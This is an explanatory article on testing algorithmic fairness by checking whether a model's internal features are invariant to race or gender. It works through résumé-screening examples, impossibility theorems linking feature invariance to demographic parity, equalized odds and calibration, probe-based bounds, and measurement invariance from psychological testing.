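# Testing fairness by checking whether a model's internal features are invariant to race and gender

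## What it means for learned features to be invariant to race or gender

A trained model computes a set of internal numbers, its learned features, from an input and uses them to produce its output. One proposed test of fairness checks whether these features stay the same, or keep the same distribution, when a person's race or gender changes. Features that pass are invariant to that attribute. Most fairness tests instead measure outputs, such as who gets a loan or how often a model errs for each group. The rationale for testing features is that if nothing inside the model varies with race, its output should not depend on race either. Researchers have trained models to pass such tests since 2013, and they disagree about what a pass or a fail shows about the fairness of the outputs.

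### A résumé screener with no race column

An employer might use a trained model to pick applicants for interview, deleting each applicant's race from the application form before the file reaches the model. The remaining input, X, is the résumé, with a name, a postcode, a college, some jobs and perhaps some hobbies. A first stage g turns the résumé into a list of numbers Z = g(X), called the representation. A second stage h, called the head, turns the representation into a score R = h(Z), here the estimated chance that the applicant would do the job well. Applicants whose score reaches a threshold get an interview, written Ŷ = 1. The label Y is the recorded outcome that the model learned to predict. The protected attribute A is a group characteristic, such as race or gender, on which the decision should not improperly depend. The notation follows *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic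 Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), which also requires that neither g nor h take A as an input.

Real representations contain many numbers. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) use a public text model that turns each name into 1,024 numbers, which are similar for names with shared linguistic roots. None of these numbers is labelled "ethnicity", but a small network can use them to estimate a person's race.

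Deleting the race box therefore does little, because the rest of the file is full of cues, a cue being anything in the input that signals the attribute. American researchers and regulators routinely estimate race from just two cues, surname and address, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

P(A | surname, place) ∝ P(A | surname) × P(A | place) / P(A)

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. Suppose a group makes up 12% of the population, 40% of the people with a certain surname and 50% of the people in a certain neighbourhood. The formula gives someone with that surname in that neighbourhood an 83% probability of belonging to the group. *STRATA* (2025) puts the method's accuracy on Florida voters at about 85%. The method works less well for rare surnames. As Dasanaike and Imai point out, the 2020 Census tables cover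 about 90% of the population, and for everyone else the standard method relies on the neighbourhood. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted the method to enforce fair lending law, so auditors can work without race data by using the same redundancy that makes column deletion ineffective.

Many weak cues can together reveal a person's race or gender as well as a few strong ones. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a slight correlation with being female. One such visit is almost no help in predicting a person's gender, but a whole browsing history helps a good deal. If a model used the race column and the employer removes that column and retrains, the new model will tend to draw the same information from the other columns and learn much the same function.

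Résumés can reveal gender even after explicit markers are removed. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, took 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms and paired men with women of similar experience, degree and skills. They deleted names, email addresses, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies, then trained classifiers to predict gender. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple word-frequency model reached 0.75 and a transformer language model 0.82. They had to remove the 40,000 features most predictive of gender to lower the transformer's AUC to 0.54, and a screening model began to lose accuracy on the same résumés well before that point. They did not retrain the gender classifier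 on the stripped text, so even 0.54 may understate how much gender information remained.

Later studies of newer models found similar results. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) tested models on medical residency letters in which every name and pronoun had been changed to a female one. The models still guessed the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models résumés without names and asked for each candidate's ethnicity. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997, where 1 means every guess is right, and relied mostly on the languages listed. However, Tan and colleagues had added stereotyped markers to the résumés, so ethnicity should be harder to guess from ordinary ones.

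### Three meanings of "invariant"

Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group. For two groups a and b,

P(Z | A = a) = P(Z | A = b), or Z ⊥ A for short.

Someone who sees only Z then learns nothing about the applicant's group.

Class-conditional invariance makes the same demand separately among people with the same label:

P(Z | Y, A = a) = P(Z | Y, A = b), or Z ⊥ A | Y.

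The features must have the same distribution in both groups among applicants who would do the job well, and also among those who would not. The overall distributions may still differ if the groups have different base rates (shares of people with the positive label). Measurement invariance, a closely related idea in psychological testing, compares people with the same level of the trait instead of the same recorded label.

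Counterfactual invariance concerns one applicant at a time. Let X(a) be the résumé a person would have had as a member of group a, with everything else fixed. The representation g is counterfactually invariant if g(X(a)) = g(X(b)) for every applicant. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) states this condition for a model's prediction rather than its features. Applied to race or gender, the condition matches the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), under which a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

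"Everything else fixed" can mean two things. An auditor can change only the name on a résumé. But someone born into another group might also have grown up in another neighbourhood and gone to another college, and a causal model may count those changes too. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that when every input depends causally on the attribute, only constant functions are counterfactually invariant for almost all causal models with discrete variables, so a screener would have to give everybody the same result.

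### Twenty-four applicants

Suppose 12 people from each group apply for a job. Eight in group a and four in group b could do the job. For simplicity, let Z be a single number, either 1 or 0, and suppose everyone with Z = 1 gets an interview.

| Applicants | Number | Z = 1, equal-share screener | Z = 1, equal-error screener | Z = 1, one-bar screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, could do the job (Y = 1) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
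| Group a, could not (Y = 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group b, could do the job (Y = 1) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Group b, could not (Y = 0) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The equal-share screener uses names to tell the groups apart, ranks people on a work test, and takes the top half of each group. It is marginally invariant because six of the 12 people in each group have Z = 1. The other two screeners are not marginally invariant. The equal-error screener gives Z = 1 to seven people in one group and five in the other, and the one-bar screener gives it to ten and five.

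Class-conditional invariance holds only for the equal-error screener. In each group, that screener assigns Z = 1 to three quarters of the capable applicants and one quarter of the rest.

Counts alone cannot show whether a model is counterfactually invariant. That requires knowing the model's rule or rerunning the model on altered résumés. If the one-bar screener ignores names and passes everyone above a single mark on the work test, changing a name doesn't change its decision, so it is counterfactually invariant with respect to names, although it fails both statistical conditions. The equal-share screener passes the marginal condition but is not counterfactually invariant. It rejects two capable people from group a who would have passed with group-b names, because group b's bar is lower. The equal-error screener's counts are consistent with both a rule that ignores names and one that uses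 them.

This gap between group statistics and individual treatment would remain with larger numbers. If a screener interviews half of each group, it could be that nobody's result depends on group, or that every result would flip if the person's group changed. Fawkes and Evans show that no set of statistical independences bounds how often a yes-or-no output would stay the same under that change. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) similarly points out that for any predictor with equal acceptance rates, one can construct a causal model that fits all the data and in which the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

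The same table illustrates the three standard fairness criteria for outputs. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The equal-share screener meets it because it passes 50% of each group. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The equal-error screener meets it, with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% in both groups. Calibration by group requires a score of r to correspond to a probability r of the outcome in every group, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A) = r. If the one-bar screener gives a score of 0.8 to everyone it passes and 0 to everyone else, it is calibrated in both groups. Eight of the ten people it passes in group a and four of the five it passes in group b can do the job, and none of those it rejects can.

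Each screener meets one criterion and fails the other two because the base rates are unequal. If Z satisfies either of the first two invariances, any prediction computed from Z alone satisfies the corresponding criterion.

As a side effect of demographic parity, two of the equal-share screener's six picks from group b cannot do the job, while everyone it picks from group a can. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that an employer who chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other can keep acceptance rates equal while building up a bad track record for the second group.

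### Encoded, used, unequal, unfair

Discussions of biased features often confuse four questions. One is whether the representation Z encodes the attribute A, meaning that someone could predict A from Z better than chance on a given dataset. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a separate classifier trained for the purpose. For the one-bar screener, guessing "group a" when Z = 1 and "group b" when Z = 0 is right for 17 of the 24 applicants, or 71%, against 50% for chance. Its representation therefore encodes group, even though it doesn't use names, because base rates differ between the groups. Parikh and colleagues stress that whether a representation encodes an attribute depends on the evaluation data as well as on the model.

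A model can encode the attribute without using it, or use it without encoding it, even with 24 people and a one-number representation. The equal-share screener sets its cutoff by the applicant's name, yet the best guess about group from its Z is right half the time, no better than a coin flip.

Anyone with a model's decisions and the group labels can check whether its outputs differ between groups, without looking inside the model. For example, the one-bar screener selects 83% of group a and 42% of group b for interviews.

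Whether such a difference is unfair depends on facts that aren't in the table. If Y accurately records who can do the job, an employer has some defence for the one-bar screener's gap. But if Y records the ratings of past managers who marked group b down, the label and every rate computed from it reflect their prejudice. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that criteria of this kind cannot, in general, distinguish a spiteful decision-maker from one whose applicants come from an unequal society. Both cases may be cause for concern, but they need different remedies.

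### Where the idea came from

The hope of making models fair through their features goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). The paper built on a division of labour that Cynthia Dwork and co-workers proposed in 2011. In that arrangement, an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, converts people's records into a new representation. Vendors receive only that representation and build whatever classifiers they want.

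Zemel and colleagues made the conversion learnable. Their method places several "prototypes" in the space of possible records and gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, higher for nearer ones. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties. The first grows when the two groups differ in their average probability of belonging to any prototype, the second when the prototypes describe the original records badly, and the third when the label is predicted wrongly. The first penalty approximately enforces marginal invariance. The method was meant to produce a "sanitized" representation, without information about group membership, that would make any classification algorithm fair.

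Safe reuse remained central to this research. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, designed their representations for third parties with unknown objectives. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, concluded that being able to hand representations to others in this way is the approach's only remaining unique advantage, since other methods are at least as good when the only aim is fair decisions. They also found that many fair-representation methods leave group information recoverable.

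### A risk to remove, or information the model needs

On one view, developers should remove encoded group information, because a model trained on a biased recruiter's decisions will pick up whatever proxies for gender it can find unless they are removed. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, add a practical argument. Language models can infer race from a college affiliation on an anonymised résumé, and real hiring prompts vary so much that nobody can check the outputs under all of them. They would rather neutralise the race and gender signals inside the model once than instruct it to be fair every time. They propose removing only the signals' influence on the decision, not everything the model has learned about race or gender.

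Parikh and colleagues defend the opposite view, that encoding group membership is often harmless and sometimes necessary. If a disease is more common in one group, good disease features will differ between the groups, and forcing them to match discards information useful for diagnosis. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated by group, but generally only if the model can detect group membership. Parikh and colleagues still accept that models can exploit group membership as a shortcut, and report that all their conventionally trained models encoded more of it than accurate prediction required. They would remove only this excess.

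If a model's outputs are unfair because it encodes race, models that encode race more strongly should show larger gaps between groups, and removing the information should narrow those gaps with little loss of accuracy. If the encoding mostly reflects real differences in base rates, its strength should be only weakly related to the gaps, and removing all of it should create new errors.

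## What invariance guarantees about outputs, and what it does not

Algebra alone settles part of the disagreement over encoded group information. If a model's features are invariant to group, its outputs must meet certain fairness criteria and, when base rates differ between groups, cannot meet certain others. But a model can meet the guaranteed criteria without having invariant features.

### From features to outputs

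Take a marginally invariant representation and any head h that computes the score R from Z alone. Collect all the values of Z to which the head gives a score of t or more, and call this set S(t). Then

P(R ≥ t | A = a) = P(Z in S(t) | A = a) = P(Z in S(t) | A = b) = P(R ≥ t | A = b).

The outer equalities hold because scoring at least t and having Z in S(t) are the same event, and the middle one holds by marginal invariance. If t is the interview threshold, both groups get interviews at the same rate, which is demographic parity. The argument works for any threshold and any head attached later.

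For class-conditional invariance, the same steps apply among people with the same label. They give equal true positive rates among those with Y = 1 and equal false positive rates among those with Y = 0, which together are equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues present both proofs.

Both guarantees depend on the head receiving only Z, apart from any randomness that doesn't depend on group. If a recruiter uses perfectly invariant features but also requires a second reference from applicants in certain postcodes, the decision depends on postcode too. Interview rates can then differ by race, even though the features still pass the test. Using a separate threshold for each group has the same effect.

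### Conflicts with the other criteria

Write π0 for the base rate of group a and π1 for that of group b. A group's overall distribution of Z is a mixture of its distributions among people with positive and negative labels:

P(Z | A = a) = π0 P(Z | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − π0) P(Z | Y = 0, A = a),

and likewise for group b with π1. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use this identity to show that useful features cannot have both invariances. Under class-conditional invariance A drops out of the right-hand side, and under marginal invariance the left-hand sides are equal. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

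0 = (π0 − π1) × [P(Z | Y = 1) − P(Z | Y = 0)].

If the base rates differ, the bracket must be zero. Z then has the same distribution among people who can do the job and people who can't, so it can't help tell them apart. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that fair feature learning is impossible, but only because they require both invariances. A developer who wants just one can achieve it, as the equal-share and equal-error screeners did.

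Calibration by group conflicts with each invariance on its own. If a score is calibrated in a group, its average there equals the group's base rate. Marginal invariance makes the two groups' average scores equal, so if their base rates differ, the score cannot be calibrated in both groups.

For class-conditional invariance, let u be the average score of people with Y = 1 and v that of people with Y = 0, the same in both groups. Calibration then requires

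π0 = π0 u + (1 − π0) v and π1 = π1 u + (1 − π1) v.

Subtracting gives u − v = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so u must be 1 and v must be 0, which only a perfect predictor achieves. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published this result in 2017, after a public dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates overall. Researchers working on educational and employment tests had proved similar results by the 1970s.

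The conflict with calibration applies to scores. Parikh and colleagues note that yes-or-no decisions made by thresholding calibrated scores can still have equal error rates.

### The price in errors

Marginal invariance also puts a floor under a model's mistakes. Let e0 and e1 be the shares of groups a and b for whom the decision disagrees with the label. Under demographic parity the model accepts the same share q of each group. In group a, q can differ from the base rate only through mistakes, since each wrong acceptance adds one person to the accepted and each wrong rejection takes one away. So |q − π0| ≤ e0, and in the same way |q − π1| ≤ e1. Going from π0 to π1 by way of q can't be shorter than going directly, and therefore

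e0 + e1 ≥ |π0 − π1|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Parikh and colleagues also credit McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*.

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The best possible model under parity can still divide the errors in different ways:

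| Share accepted in each group | Errors per 100 people, group a | Errors per 100 people, group b |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 30 (wrongly accepted) |
| 45% | 15 (wrongly rejected) | 15 (wrongly accepted) |
| 30% | 30 (wrongly rejected) | 0 |

Overall accuracy can hide this. If group b makes up a tenth of the applicants, the model in the top row is wrong about only 3% of people, all in group b.

The floor proves that some accuracy must be lost, but it can be a poor guide to how much, because models' actual errors on real data can be far above it. Zhao and Gordon used census records in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000, a difference that sets the floor at 0.197. In their ordinary network, the error rates for men and women added up to 0.275. With the strongest pressure to hide gender from the features, the sum rose to 0.360 while the parity gap fell from 18.9 to 2.8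 points.

Zhao and Gordon also proved that marginally invariant features limit the difference between two groups' error rates. The difference is at most the label noise in the two groups plus the disagreement between the best decision rule for each group, so accuracy is similar across groups when this total is small. However, groups with identical feature distributions can have different base rates only if the same features go with different labels. The total is therefore never smaller than the base-rate gap, and the bound is weak when base rates are far apart.

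Matsui Smola and Smola work out how much a model can gain by giving up a little of each criterion. For yes-or-no decisions, their bound is

TPR − FPR ≤ (parity gap + error-rate gap) / |π0 − π1|,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates within a group, and the error-rate gap is the larger of the between-group gaps in TPR and FPR. The base rates of the 24 applicants were 2/3 and 1/3. The equal-share screener has no parity gap and an error-rate gap of 0.25, so the limit is 0.75. The equal-error screener has a parity gap of 1/6 and no error-rate gap, so the limit is 0.5. Both screeners sit exactly on their limits. To separate capable applicants from the rest any better, either would have to accept larger gaps.

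### Nearly invariant features

Trained features are never exactly invariant, so an auditor needs to know how much harm a small leak can do. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, answered this by treating every decision as a guess about group. Read "interview" as "group a" and "no interview" as "group b", where group a is the one that gets more interviews. The balanced accuracy of this guess, meaning the average of its accuracy in the two groups, is

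½ [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) + P(Ŷ = 0 | A = b)] = ½ (1 + parity gap).

Now let B be the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe on Z. No guess computed from Z can beat B, and the interview decision is such a guess. So for any head,

parity gap ≤ 2B − 1.

No head can produce a parity gap of more than 10 percentage points if B is 0.55, or more than 60 points if B is 0.8. Nobody can tighten this bound, because a malicious employer could reach it by using the best probe as the hiring rule. McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, adds that the same analysis, applied among people with the same label, limits the gaps in true and false positive rates.

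Two groups' selection rates can differ by a few percentage points and still be far apart as a ratio. With B at 0.55, a head could interview 12% of one group and 2% of the other. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule" compares selection rates by their ratio, which here is about 17%. McNamara and colleagues proved a separate bound on the ratio, which depends on the single value of Z that most strongly indicates group membership. For two groups of equal size, the ratio stays at 80% or above if neither group's probability exceeds 5/9 given any value of Z.

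Both bounds depend on the best possible probe, which no auditor has. The balanced accuracy of the probe an auditor trains shows only that B is at least that high (leaving sampling error aside), while the bound on the parity gap needs an upper limit on B. For example, suppose half of group a has Z = −1, the other half has Z = 1, and everyone in group b has Z = 0. Logistic regression, the usual simple probe, fits a slope of zero to this pattern. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, so the auditor might conclude that no parity gap is possible. But a head that squares Z can select everyone in group a for an interview and nobody in group b.

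McNamara and colleagues point out that this creates a bad incentive, since a company can make its features look fair by testing them with a weak probe. Cerrato and colleagues proved that the gap between real and ideal probes can be very wide. If every layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, no information is lost, and the best possible probe does as well on Z as on the original data. Probes that people actually train may still do worse on Z, because the network has moved the groups closer together and made them harder to separate. The result doesn't cover networks that add random noise, round their numbers coarsely, or use the common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero.

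### Insensitive outputs from revealing features

A model's features can reveal group perfectly even if its head doesn't use that information. Suppose Z has two coordinates, a work-test mark M and a number G that is 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and the head is h(M, G) = M. A probe can identify everyone's group from G, so B = 1 and the bound allows any parity gap. Yet changing G never changes a score. If the marks also have the same distribution in both groups, the output satisfies demographic parity, and if they have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, it satisfies equalized odds. So neither kind of invariance is necessary for the criterion it guarantees.

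Invariance is also stricter than the output criteria, even when nothing in Z is a direct group marker. Parity at a threshold requires only that the same share of each group scores above it. Suppose 40% of each group does, but one group's scores cluster near the threshold while the other's are widely spread. Interview rates are equal, but the features can't be marginally invariant, because invariant features would give both groups' scores the same spread. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) warns that matching risk distributions in this way may erase important differences between groups of patients. Developers can avoid this problem by enforcing the output criterion directly.

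### Equal marks, unequal treatment

The equal-share screener used a lower cutoff for group b, and marginal invariance can make such unequal treatment unavoidable. Suppose marks on a work test are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in group a and from 0 to 80 in group b. A representation that preserves the order of marks within each group and has the same distribution in both must be equivalent to each person's percentile within their own group. It therefore treats a mark of 60 as the 60th percentile in group a and the 75th in group b.

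If the employer interviews everyone above the 70th percentile within their group, an applicant from group a needs more than 70 marks and one from group b needs more than 56. An applicant with 60 marks therefore gets an interview if they are from group b but not if they are from group a.

A rule that uses only the raw mark can't reward high marks and still pass both groups at the same rate. Suppose 20% of group a and nobody in group b scores above 80, and the rule passes everyone above 80 plus a share x of those below. It then passes 0.8x + 0.2 of group a and x of group b. These rates are equal only when x = 1, which means everybody passes.

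Whether the percentile rule is unfair depends on whether a mark of 60 indicates the same ability in both groups, which psychologists investigate by testing for measurement invariance. US employment law is less flexible because a 1991 amendment to Title VII prohibits different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, even when the employer means to help a disadvantaged group.

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that neural networks moved closer to parity, meaning equal rates of positive answers across groups, by separating the groups more sharply in their features. They trained image models on photographs of celebrities to predict labels such as "smiling" or "attractive", with a penalty for giving positive answers at different rates to groups such as men and women. The penalty applied only to the outputs, so training could shape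 the features in any way that helped. For each of 72 pairs of target and protected attribute, they trained 12 networks with penalties of different strengths, then trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 cases, stronger penalties went with more accurate probes. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, the probe reached 98% accuracy.

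Lohaus and colleagues then checked whether the decisions depended on that separation. They approximated each penalised network with a weighted sum of two heads, one predicting the target and one predicting gender. This approximation matched the network's decisions about as closely as a retrained copy did. They then replaced each person's gender value in the approximation with the typical value for the other gender. For the networks closest to parity, this changed up to about 30% of decisions, whereas retraining with a different random seed changed about 7%. Few decisions changed where the penalty had barely reduced the disparity.

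This is good evidence about penalties on outputs, though the swap took place in a stand-in network rather than the original. It is weaker evidence about training for invariant features. Lohaus and colleagues did not expect such methods to show the same pattern in the last layer, since the methods are meant to remove group information there. They left open whether earlier layers might show it. The percentile example suggests that earlier layers sometimes must, because a network that turns 60 marks into "60th" for one person and "75th" for another has to infer each person's group from cues before the last layer.

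### When base rates change

A model can pass a marginal invariance test on one population and fail it on another with no change to the model. Suppose group b's base rate rises from 1/3 to 2/3, perhaps because the employer starts to advertise at better colleges, so that the two groups are now equally qualified. Within each group, the distribution of the screener's features stays the same among capable people and among the rest. The equal-share screener passes every capable person in group b and a quarter of the rest, so it now passes 75% of group b, while it still passes 50% of group a.

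The equal-error screener still passes three quarters of the capable people and one quarter of the others in each group. Its true and false positive rates therefore stay equal across groups, and because the base rates are now equal, it also satisfies parity.

The difference arises because the base rates are the weights in the mixture formula for P(Z | A) but don't appear in P(Z | Y, A). Parikh and colleagues proved the general result, and their experiments agreed with it. Base rates also matter when auditors choose test data. Researchers often resample a dataset to even out the labels, and that alone can change whether a model passes the marginal test, which compares P(Z | A) across groups.

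The result assumes that P(X | Y, A) stays fixed. This is plausible when the label produces the input, as when a disease produces a shadow on an X-ray, but less so when the input helps to produce the label. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that the right kind of invariance depends on which of these holds. Class-conditional invariance suited their example of recognising digits, where the digit determines the pixels. Marginal invariance suited their example of predicting whether readers find a review helpful, where the text influences the rating. In both examples the unwanted attribute was an artificial marker, such as coloured noise on the image, with only a spurious link to the label, whereas race and gender are rarely so separate from everything else.

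### What the label hides

Class-conditional invariance treats everyone with the same label as comparable. Suppose half of the sick patients in group a are severely ill, but only a fifth of those in group b are, and the label records only "sick". If the model's features mark half of the sick patients in group a as urgent, they must also mark half in group b. At best, all the marked patients in group a are severely ill, but only 20 of every 50 in group b are. A doctor who trusts the mark will spend time on mild cases in group b that would be better spent on severe cases in group a. Marking a fifth of the sick patients in each group instead would leave most of group a's severe cases unmarked. Parikh and colleagues make the general objection that once the features Z match across groups within a label, the same value of Z no longer means the same severity.

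Class-conditional invariance also does not correct for biased labels. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants in each group can do the job, but past managers recorded 60 as capable in group a and only 30 in group b, so the recorded base rates are 0.6 and 0.3. A screener that reproduces these records exactly has class-conditionally invariant features and perfect equalized odds, but it rejects half of the capable people in group b.

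Under marginal invariance, the screener could accept 60% of both groups. Measured against the records, it would then make 30 errors per 100 people in group b (top row of the earlier table). If it picked the right people, each of those "errors" would be a capable applicant whom the managers had rated too low. The bound on e0 + e1 applies to disagreements with the label, which are mistakes only if the label is right. McNamara warns against conditioning on the label when its collection was discriminatory, and adds that even accurate labels may reflect a history of disadvantage. This is a real argument for marginal invariance, but it requires some evidence from outside the dataset that the labels are wrong.

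### A guarantee that covers later users

Fair representations were originally meant to be safe for others to reuse. Invariance suits this aim better than an output criterion, which applies to only one head. McNamara and colleagues give the example of a credit bureau that prepares data for a bank's loan decisions while a regulator oversees both. The bank may train a new head for each product, and a parity check on the old head is no evidence about the new one. In the example with the coordinate G, the first head ignores group, but the bank could easily train a second head that uses it. If the bureau releases only marginally invariant features, the bank can't train a head on them that has a parity gap, even deliberately.

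A longer list of output tests would not give the regulator the same protection. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, any finite list of average comparisons that the groups pass omits at least one that they fail. They conclude that no checklist can certify fairness. That conclusion assumes that every statistical difference between groups is unfair, including a real difference in how many people can repay a loan. Still, if a regulator distrusts the bank and cannot predict what it will do with the data, the only way to ensure in advance that the groups pass every comparison is to match their whole distributions.

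This protection can also leave honest users worse off, because a trusted bank with access to the original data could always reach at least as good a balance of accuracy and fairness. McNamara and colleagues call this extra loss the "cost of mistrust". The guarantee also holds only if the bank has nothing but the features, so it fails if the bank joins them to its own address records. Class-conditional invariance covers only the label that the bureau matched on, so features that match among people who repay loans might not match among people who make insurance claims. Marginal invariance covers any label, but only while the mix of customers stays the same.

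There is also little evidence about how well such features work when people reuse them for new tasks. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) observes that many recent papers judge a method mainly on the prediction task used as a proxy for usefulness during training. This rewards methods for keeping what that task needs and discarding information that a later user might want.

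## Measurement invariance in psychological testing and its relation to learned features

When one group scores lower than another on an arithmetic test, the scores alone do not show why. The groups may differ in arithmetic ability, or wordy questions may penalise people who are still learning the language. Measurement invariance rules out the second explanation. It applies to people with the same ability, but nobody can observe ability directly, so psychologists have had to work out how much they can learn about a test's fairness from the answers alone.

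### Equal scores for equal ability

Write T for a person's test score and θ for the trait that the test measures. The test is measurement invariant if

p(T | θ, A) = p(T | θ).

A test is measurement invariant if, among people with the same level of the measured trait, θ, scores have the same distribution in every group. Individual scores still vary by chance, and groups may have different average scores if they differ in their average level of the trait. Gideon Mellenbergh stated this condition in 1989 and William Meredith in 1993. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts defend it as the best definition of an unbiased test in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008).

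Testing the condition requires a model of how the trait produces scores. The usual choice is the factor model,

T = τ + λθ + ε.

Here τ is the expected score of someone with θ = 0, the loading λ is the number of points gained per unit of the trait, and ε is random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, measurement invariance means that τ, λ and the variance of ε are the same in every group. If only τ differs, say 10 in group a and 7 in group b, people in group b score three points lower on average than equally able people in group a. If λ is smaller in group b, its members gain fewer points for the same increase in ability. If only the error variance is larger in group b, equally able people in the two groups get the same scores on average, but scores in group b vary more by chance.

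Researchers can't estimate these numbers from one score per person, because θ is unknown. They therefore use tests with several items and give each item its own equation, X_i = τ_i + λ_i θ + ε_i. Answers to items that depend on the same trait tend to be correlated, and researchers can estimate the loadings from the strength of these correlations. In multi-group factor analysis, they fit the equations to all the groups at once and add constraints one step at a time.

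| Step | What the model now holds equal across groups | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which traits | The test measures a different set of traits in each group |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ_i | The same gain in the trait changes some answers more in one group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ_i | People with the same trait give different answers on average |
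| Strict | Also the error variances | The average answers match, but some items are noisier in one group |

After each step, researchers use a significance test or an index of fit to check how much worse the constrained model reproduces the observed averages, variances and correlations. If a constraint makes the fit much worse, they reject it and look for the items responsible.

Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance, under which the gap between the groups' average answers to an item equals the item's loading times the gap in the average trait. For three items with loadings of 1, 2 and 3 and a trait gap of 2, the gaps in the answers should be 2, 4 and 6. If the third gap is 9, that item's intercept is three points lower in group b.

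Now suppose the groups are equally able, but all three intercepts are too low in group b, by 2, 4 and 6 points. The gaps in the answers are again 2, 4 and 6, and no statistical test on the answers can tell the two cases apart. Factor analysis can find an item that doesn't fit the pattern of the others, but not a bias that all the items share in proportion to their loadings, so a test that passes every step may still be unfair.

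### One phrase in English and Spanish

Researchers also look for bias one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning if people with the same trait but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly:

P(X_i = 1 | θ, A) ≠ P(X_i = 1 | θ).

Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, describes an item from the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning, that asks patients to repeat the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts". The Spanish version, "no hay peros que valgan", is a faithful translation but much easier to say. Suppose that, among patients with the same level of functioning, 80% of Spanish speakers and 60% of English speakers repeat their phrase correctly. The item then favours Spanish speakers by 20 percentage points, even if it measures functioning well within each language.

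Five research teams analysed the same answers to this test with different methods. They agreed on only nine of its 21 items, finding that five functioned equally for English and Spanish speakers and four didn't. English speakers found it easier to name the season, the state and the city, while Spanish speakers found it easier to repeat the phrase. These biases almost exactly cancelled in the total score, so deleting the four worst items could have made the whole test less fair.

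The teams disagreed about the other items mainly because they used different thresholds for calling an item biased. Differential item functioning is a matter of degree, and a difference of exactly zero is very unlikely. As Borsboom points out, a significance test on a large enough sample would probably flag every item in every test. An auditor who checks a network's features on millions of records would face the same problem and need to decide how large a difference matters.

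### Equal measurement against equal prediction

An older definition of test fairness, which Cleary published in 1968, concerns what scores predict. Under predictive invariance, people with the same score have the same prospects whatever their group:

p(Y | T, A) = p(Y | T),

where Y is a later outcome such as college grades. Calibration by group is a close relative. For years, many psychologists seem to have treated equal measurement and equal prediction as roughly the same property. In 1997 Roger Millsap showed that, in factor models with a single trait, a test generally cannot have both if the groups differ in that trait.

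The conflict comes from measurement error. Put the test on a scale where τ = 0 and λ = 1, and let r be its reliability, the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from the trait. If traits and errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of someone's trait from their score is

E(θ | T, A) = rT + (1 − r)μ,

where μ is the average trait in that person's group. Truman Kelley published this formula in 1927. Suppose that r is 0.8 and that the average trait is 100 in group a and 90 in group b. For people who score 100, the best estimate is 100 in group a and 98 in group b. A high score can come from high ability or from luck, and luck is the likelier explanation in a group where high ability is rarer.

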